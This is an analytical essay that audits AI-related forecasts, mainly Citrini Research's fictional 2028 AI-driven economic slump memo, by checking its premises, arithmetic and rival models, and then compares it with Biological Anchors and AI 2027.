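Readers can check the work of forecasters who state their assumptions, though those forecasters may be no more accurate than others. The procedure below lists the checks in order, and most of them also work, at least partly, on a forecast that is only a story.

| Step | Question | A forecast passes if | Possible with only a story? |
|---|---|---|---|
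| 1. Restate the outcome | What would count as coming true, and by when? | People with opposite views would score it the same way | Yes |
| 2. List the premises | What has to hold for the conclusion to follow? | Every link in the argument has a written premise | Yes |
| 3. Trace the numbers | What source or rule does each number come from? | A reader can find it | Yes |
| 4. Reproduce the result | Do the premises give the stated conclusion? | An outsider gets the same answer | Isolated sums only |
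| 5. Vary the inputs | Which inputs move the conclusion, alone or together? | The forecaster gave ranges and reported their effect | After rebuilding |
| 6. Feed in absurd data | Does nonsense change the conclusion? | It does, or the forecaster can explain why not | As a thought experiment |
| 7. Try a rival structure | Would another reasonable account of the causes end the same way? | The conclusion survives, or the forecaster defends the choice | Yes |
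| 8. Rate provenance | How well supported are the inputs that matter? | The influential inputs have good evidence | Yes |
| 9. Find the smallest reversal | How little has to change for the conclusion to fail? | Only an implausibly large change would do it | After rebuilding |
| 10. Name signposts | What would show early that a premise is failing? | The events are dated and measurable | Yes |

Besides inputs and structural assumptions, the list of premises should cover three other kinds. *Omissions* are causes the forecaster left out. *Conditions* are circumstances the forecaster takes as given, such as the absence of a war. *Judgements* are adjustments the forecaster makes by hand, such as Lifland's move to 2030 from the dates his models produced. Omissions are the hardest to find because nobody wrote them down. To find them, it helps to follow each event one step further than the forecaster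 did. When a company saves money, for example, someone receives that money and does something with it.

"After rebuilding" means the auditor has to write the calculation that the storyteller didn't. The results then depend partly on the auditor's version, and the storyteller can fairly reply that they meant something else.

### A memo from June 2028

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026) is a good test of the procedure because it contains no model and many people took it seriously. Citrini Research, an investment research firm that James van Geelen founded in 2023, published the essay on 22 February 2026 under the headline "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", with Alap Shah as co-author. The essay is a fictional memo, dated 30 June 2028, that looks back on an economic slump caused by AI.

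The social media post that launched the essay had 19 million views in a day, according to Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026). Software and financial shares fell that week. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026), the economics blogger Noah Smith doubted that the essay had told analysts anything new, and attributed the fall to frightened traders selling the companies it named.

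In the story, AI agents become good enough at programming in late 2025 that companies start building their own software or demanding discounts from suppliers. Companies also cut office staff, so ServiceNow, which charges for each user, loses revenue. It responds by cutting 15% of its workforce and spending the savings on AI. Laid-off professionals spend less or take gig work, where they push down other people's wages. Companies that sell to consumers then lose sales and turn to AI to protect their profits. From 2027, software companies default on their loans, life insurers turn out to hold the debt, and investors begin to worry about $13 trillion of mortgages.

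By June 2028 unemployment is 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. The labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, has fallen from 56% in 2024 to 46%.

### Restating the outcome and listing the premises

The unemployment rate and the share index are easy to score. The claim that AI caused the slump is harder to score, and it is what made people read the essay. According to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*, prediction markets count the scenario as having occurred if at least three of five economic conditions hold before July 2028, such as unemployment over 10% or a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500. An ordinary banking crisis might meet conditions like these even if AI played no part. A better test would also require unemployment to rise faster among office workers than among others while output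 per hour grew unusually quickly.

| Kind of premise | In the story |
|---|---|
| Input | White-collar workers hold half of all jobs and drive about 75% of discretionary spending |
| Input | A 2% fall in white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4% |
| Structure | Companies that lose sales buy more AI and cut more staff |
| Structure | AI can also do most of the new jobs it creates |
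| Omission | How fast laid-off people find work, what owners do with their profits, how far prices fall |
| Condition | Congress debates a rescue but hasn't passed one by June 2028 |
| Judgement | The 10.2% and the 38% |

Smith complained that without an explicit model nobody can see what the story assumes about how the economy works. The central loop can be written as two relations, though. With jobs measured as a percentage of white-collar jobs and sales as a percentage of discretionary spending, they are

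*jobs lost = a × AI progress + b × fall in sales*

*fall in sales = c × jobs lost − offsets*

The offsets are whatever supports sales, such as spending by owners, lower prices or government payments. Without them, each 1% of jobs lost leads to another *b × c* percent in the next round. If *b × c* is 0.5, the rounds shrink, and an initial loss of 1% adds up to 2%. If it is 1 or more, the rounds never shrink, which must be what Citrini means by "no natural brake". The essay gives no figure for *a* or *b*, so it doesn't state the pace of job loss. It does give one for *c*, 3% to 4% divided by 2%, or 1.5 to 2.

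### Checking the numbers

That value of *c* doesn't fit the story's other figures. If white-collar workers account for 75% of discretionary spending, then 2% of them account for about 1.5% of it. Even if they stopped all discretionary spending the day they lost their jobs, the total would fall by 1.5%, and *c* would be 0.75.

Either of two added assumptions could produce the 3% to 4% figure. The first is that the people losing their jobs are unusually rich. Two per cent of white-collar workers is 1% of all workers, and Citrini attributes just over half of consumer spending to the top tenth of earners. If every lost job belonged to someone in that group, the people affected would account for about 5% of spending and would have to cut their spending by 60% to 80%. The second is that white-collar workers who keep their jobs get nervous. They would need to spend about 2% to 3.5% less, and those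 who lost their jobs would have to stop spending entirely. The second assumption is more believable because the essay describes worried professionals saving more, but fear among people with jobs may be more temporary than a lost salary.

The discrepancy matters for the claim that the spiral has no brake. With *c* at 1.75, the spiral keeps going if companies respond to a 1% fall in sales by cutting at least 0.57% of white-collar jobs. With *c* at 0.75, they have to cut at least 1.33%, a larger percentage than the fall in sales, in every round. Many white-collar workers also work for hospitals and governments, whose income depends little on discretionary spending.

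A further problem is that if *b × c* is at least 1, the size of the first layoff makes no difference to where the economy ends up. Laying off one clerk would eventually bring down the economy, and so would any earlier wave of office machinery. Citrini answers that earlier machines left new jobs for people to do, whereas AI can do the new jobs as well. This is a serious argument, but it makes the ending depend on whether people find other work, which the story doesn't quantify.

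The numbers are hard to trace because the essay mixes real figures with invented ones. The $5 billion loan behind the 2022 buyout of Zendesk, a customer-service software company, is presented as history, but the 2027 default on it is fictional. Invented headlines are attributed to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, and some have dates in autumn 2026 that have now passed, so a reader who sees one quoted alone could mistake it for news. At least one headline contains an error, though it doesn't affect the conclusion. It describes 487,000 new unemployment claims in a week as the highest since April 2020, but actual claims stayed above that level until about May 2021.

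Readers can reproduce some of the arithmetic, but not the 10.2% or the 38%. Citrini expects shares to fall 57% from their peak if the mortgage market cracks, leaving the S&P 500 at about 3,500. It gives the peak as 8,000, and 43% of that is 3,440.

### How quickly people find work

Unemployment depends on how many people lose jobs and how long they take to find others. If both rates hold steady, it settles at

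*unemployment rate = s / (s + f)*

where *s* is the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find one. The story's only case history is a product manager on $180,000 who searches for six months and then drives for Uber, earning $45,000. If six months is typical, *f* is about one-sixth, and an unemployment rate of 10.2% requires *s* to be about 1.9%. If people search for three months instead, the same layoffs produce a rate of 5.4%.

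Halving the search time would return the story's unemployment rate to about where it stood before the slump. Citrini gives 5.5 million job openings in October 2026 and about 1.7 unemployed people for each, which makes 9.4 million unemployed people, or 5.5% of a workforce with 160 million in jobs. The story's explanation for falling wages is also in tension with its rise in unemployment. Wages fall for everyone else because displaced professionals crowd into gig work, but a professional who is driving for Uber isn't unemployed.

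Faster re-employment wouldn't necessarily prevent the slump, because someone whose pay has dropped by three-quarters will still spend much less.

### Where the savings go

Most of the economists' objections concern the money companies save on wages. Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, attacked Citrini's term "Ghost GDP", which means output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. He pointed out that every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income to someone, so a fall in the labour share moves income to the owners of capital, who spend it or save it, and their savings pay for investment. Pierre Yared, acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made a similar complaint about basic accounting to a reporter and called the essay "an interesting piece of science fiction" (Claims Journal, 2026).

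They are right about the term, but the accounting rule doesn't prevent a slump. Companies that can't sell their output make less of it, and then income falls too. The economist Alex Imas had worked out a model of this before the essay appeared. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, he imagines an island where machines take over all the fishing and coconut picking. The workers have no wages to spend, the owners can eat only so much, and the machines stand idle. In his simplest version, which leaves out investment,

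*output = baseline spending / (1 − m)*

where *m* is the average share of each extra dollar of income that people spend. In his numerical example workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If the labour share collapses from 60% to 5%, output falls by nearly half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

The same formula applies to Citrini's labour shares. Before the labour share falls, *m* is 0.56 × 0.9 + 0.44 × 0.2, or 0.592. Afterwards it is 0.46 × 0.9 + 0.54 × 0.2, or 0.522. With baseline spending unchanged, output drops by about 15%, so a slump is possible if owners hoard most of what they gain.

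But in the story, they spend a good deal of it. In Citrini's example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Half of the $30 million saved on wages therefore goes to AI. Citrini also writes that "every dollar saved on headcount" went into AI, which contradicts the example, and never explains what happens to the other $15 million. Suppose the whole economy behaved like this company.

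| What happens to the income that moves from workers to owners | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Owners spend a fifth of it | −15% |
| Half buys AI, and owners spend a fifth of the rest | −7% |
| Owners spend or invest nine-tenths of it | none |
| Owners spend or invest all of it | +2.5% |

The direction of the economy depends on the missing $15 million. If owners spend or invest less than about $12 million of it, output falls, and if they spend more, it rises. This is the unstated quantity that most directly reverses the slump. (The table counts spending on AI as spending at home. Some of it would really pay for chips from Taiwan, which would make the American slump deeper.)

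Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, overstated what the scenario requires. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports its argument that labour income must collapse completely and owners must spend none of theirs. In Imas's model, a ten-point fall in the labour share is enough, even if owners still spend a fifth of their income. Albrecht also overestimates how much the story's investment boom can absorb. Citrini has the largest data-centre companies spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter, which is 2% to 3% of the $28 trillion economy he describes. In the calculation above, workers' spending falls by about 9% of national income. Other investment or much higher consumption by owners would have to make up the difference.

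Imas thinks AI will probably not shrink the economy. He expects the labour share to fall more gradually than in his example, and owners to find new things to want.

### Prices and the cost of AI

Citrini describes shopping agents driving down fees and prices across the economy, but gives no figure for how much consumers gain. Barro, in *Good Things Are Good*, argues that people who save money on one purchase spend it on better holidays or home renovations, which creates jobs elsewhere. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues that new products could tempt people to spend even while other prices are falling.

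With the labour shares in the story, baseline spending would have to rise by about 17% to cancel the fall in output. Imas allowed only about 5% in his example, because people can have enough of something. The real price of artificial light, for example, has fallen by a factor of 40,000 since 1800, but nobody uses 40,000 times as much. New products are the stronger argument for a large rise in spending, since nobody can predict how much people will want them.

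Citadel's strategist Frank Flight suggested another limit. Replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than people use now, so its price would rise, and companies would stop replacing people once computing cost more than wages. The economics is sound, but in this story the price would have to rise a long way first. Citrini has an AI agent doing the work of a $180,000-a-year manager for $200 a month. The manager costs $15,000 a month, so the agent's price would have to rise 75-fold to match. A stronger objection is to doubt the $200 figure, which Citrini gives without a source.

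Flight also cited current data showing that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on the year in early 2026. This is evidence against the wave of layoffs that the story starts in early 2026, but it can't rule out a collapse in 2027.

### What the government does

Axios and several investors doubted that Washington would stand by. "Politicians are not stupid people," said Salman Ahmed of the fund manager Fidelity International. Citrini's story includes two bills, one to send money to displaced workers and another to give the public a share of AI's returns, but both parties are too busy quarrelling to pass either. The policy response is therefore a stated condition, though the essay doesn't say how large a rescue would have to be.

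On the figures above, the government could close the gap by borrowing about 7.8% of GDP and paying it to workers. Citrini notes that the government ran deficits of 15% of GDP during the pandemic. Congress could prevent the slump by borrowing on that scale again, although the memo points out that everyone understood the pandemic deficits to be temporary, whereas many displaced workers may never get their old incomes back.

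Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, built a fuller model, with investment and a central bank. If policy doesn't react to automation, income moves to people who spend less of it, companies expect poor sales and invest less, and output falls while productivity rises. If the central bank keeps everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers later consume more than before because the economy grows enough to more than offset their smaller share of it.

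Fornaro and Wolf's model conflicts with both sides' accounts. Yared had said that AI would either raise production, income and spending or fail to deliver on its promise, and the slump in this model is a third possibility. In Citrini's story, interest-rate cuts fail because the problem isn't tight credit, but in the model they work until rates reach zero. Fornaro and Wolf also find that keeping people employed would raise inflation at first, and they recommend employment subsidies to help with that. They don't predict a slump or call it the most likely result.

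### Rival structures

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) starts from similar premises but describes a very different economy. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. If cognitive workers make up half the workforce, as Citrini assumes for white-collar workers, those unemployed cognitive workers alone are almost 10% of all workers. Yet GDP is growing by 15% a year, and wages outside cognitive work are 34% higher than they would be without AI, whereas in Citrini's story displaced professionals push those wages down.

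So unemployment of 10% doesn't require a slump. The boom isn't evidence against a slump either, because Korinek and colleagues left the effect of weak demand out of their model, which therefore cannot produce the spiral. They acknowledge this and attach no probabilities to their scenarios. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and Anthropic sells the kind of AI that causes the trouble in Citrini's story.

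*THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE BOOM* (Bloch, 2026) is a rival memo with the same fictional date and subtitle, in which unemployment is 3.1%. Two essays in the same format can end with unemployment rates seven points apart because nothing in the format connects the premises to the ending.

An "Engels' pause" is a milder outcome than either. The economist Robert Allen uses the term for a period in which output grows but wages don't, as in early industrial Britain. Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks America and Britain have been in one since the early 1970s. Such a pause would produce the falling labour share in Citrini's story without the crash.

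### "A scenario, not a prediction"

Citrini's defence is in the essay's second sentence, "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." Citrini wanted to explore a neglected risk, and ends the essay by saying it is certain that some of the scenario won't happen. Critics who treated 10.2% as a forecast were disputing a claim the essay didn't make.

The defence justifies omitting a probability, but a scenario still has to be consistent, and this one contradicts itself about where the saved wages go. The essay also urges investors to assess how much of their portfolios rests on assumptions that won't last the decade, but gives them little help in deciding what to do, because someone who gives the slump a 1% chance should do much less about it than someone who gives it 20%. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank thought the essay relied on narrative more than evidence but added that this didn't make it wrong.

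Aberdeen Investments' *Global Macro Research* used the essay as inspiration for its own scenario, "AI eats all the jobs", which it says is based on "more internally coherent economic dynamics". It assigns a 15% probability to another scenario, a collapse in AI spending. Rebuilding a story this way is probably the best use an investor can make of it.

Citrini offers better signposts than many modellers. In the story, job openings are below 5.5 million in October 2026, the economy is in recession by the second quarter of 2027, and unemployment claims surge that summer. But these could all happen in an ordinary recession. A more specific sign would be companies spending more on AI and cutting staff as their sales fall, because the spiral depends on that behaviour. The essay never measures it.

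### Three forecasts compared

The same ten steps apply to Cotra's Biological Anchors and the original *AI 2027* timelines model. Cotra's method does well on the absurd-data test. With effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, a starting point a million times lower delays the date by about 11 years, as it should.

| Step | Biological Anchors | *AI 2027* timelines model | Citrini Research's story |
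|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the outcome | Clear, but hard to observe | Precisely defined | Clear figures, unclear cause |
| List the premises | Thorough | Final adjustment unexplained | Main offsets missing |
| Trace the numbers | Sources explained | 10% rule unsourced | Facts mixed with fiction |
| Reproduce the result | Public spreadsheet | Public code, with an error | Isolated sums only |
| Vary the inputs | Growth rates held fixed | Most ranges given | Only after rebuilding |
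| Feed in absurd data | Date moves sensibly | Likeliest date barely moves | One layoff is enough |
| Try a rival structure | Feedback brings date forward | Curve shifts date by years | Slump can become boom |
| Rate provenance | Weak on algorithms | Measured start, guessed curve | Key figures unsupported |
| Find the smallest reversal | Faster algorithmic progress | Constant doubling time | Owners spend their gains |
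| Name signposts | Measurable growth rates | Measurable time horizons | Dated, but not specific |

### Limits of an audit

Adding up the cells to get a score would repeat the mistake Green and Armstrong made with the IPCC's projections. One serious failure can invalidate a forecast that passes every other step, and a forecast that fails most of the steps can still come true.

The calculations can also look more certain than they are. The 15% fall in output depends on spending rates that Imas chose as illustrations and didn't measure. If workers spend 80 cents of each extra dollar and owners 40, the fall is about 10%. With either pair of rates, the ending still depends on what owners do with their gains.

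Auditors have interests and opinions too. Citadel Securities trades the shares that fell, Yared works for an administration that wants confidence in the economy, and people look harder for mistakes in forecasts they dislike. An auditor can reduce this bias by writing down what would count as passing before looking at the answers, and by putting welcome forecasts through the same steps. For example, a reader who welcomed the criticism of Citrini's story would also check how Bloch gets to 3.1%.

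Another limit is the time an audit can take. Rebuilding this story took a few lines of algebra, but finding the flaws in the *AI 2027* model meant reading the code and running it. For a reader with only an hour, the most useful steps are restating the outcome, listing the premises and looking for the smallest reversal, because they show whether the other steps are worth doing. For influential models, Sarma and colleagues want several independent institutions to do the testing, so that it doesn't depend on individual bloggers taking an interest.

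This procedure works poorly when the evidence is secret. AI companies are best placed to measure how much AI is speeding up their own research, but Sarma and colleagues note that each may be reluctant to share the figures for fear of competitors and regulators. Outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be much less reliable. A company forecaster who says "I've seen the next model" may well know more than any auditor, but readers can't tell whether the forecaster is bluffing. One remedy is for the company to let an independent group look inside, as Anthropic did with METR. If the company won't allow that, the forecaster can still publish the rule and the conclusions it would give for a range of values of the secret input, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on it.
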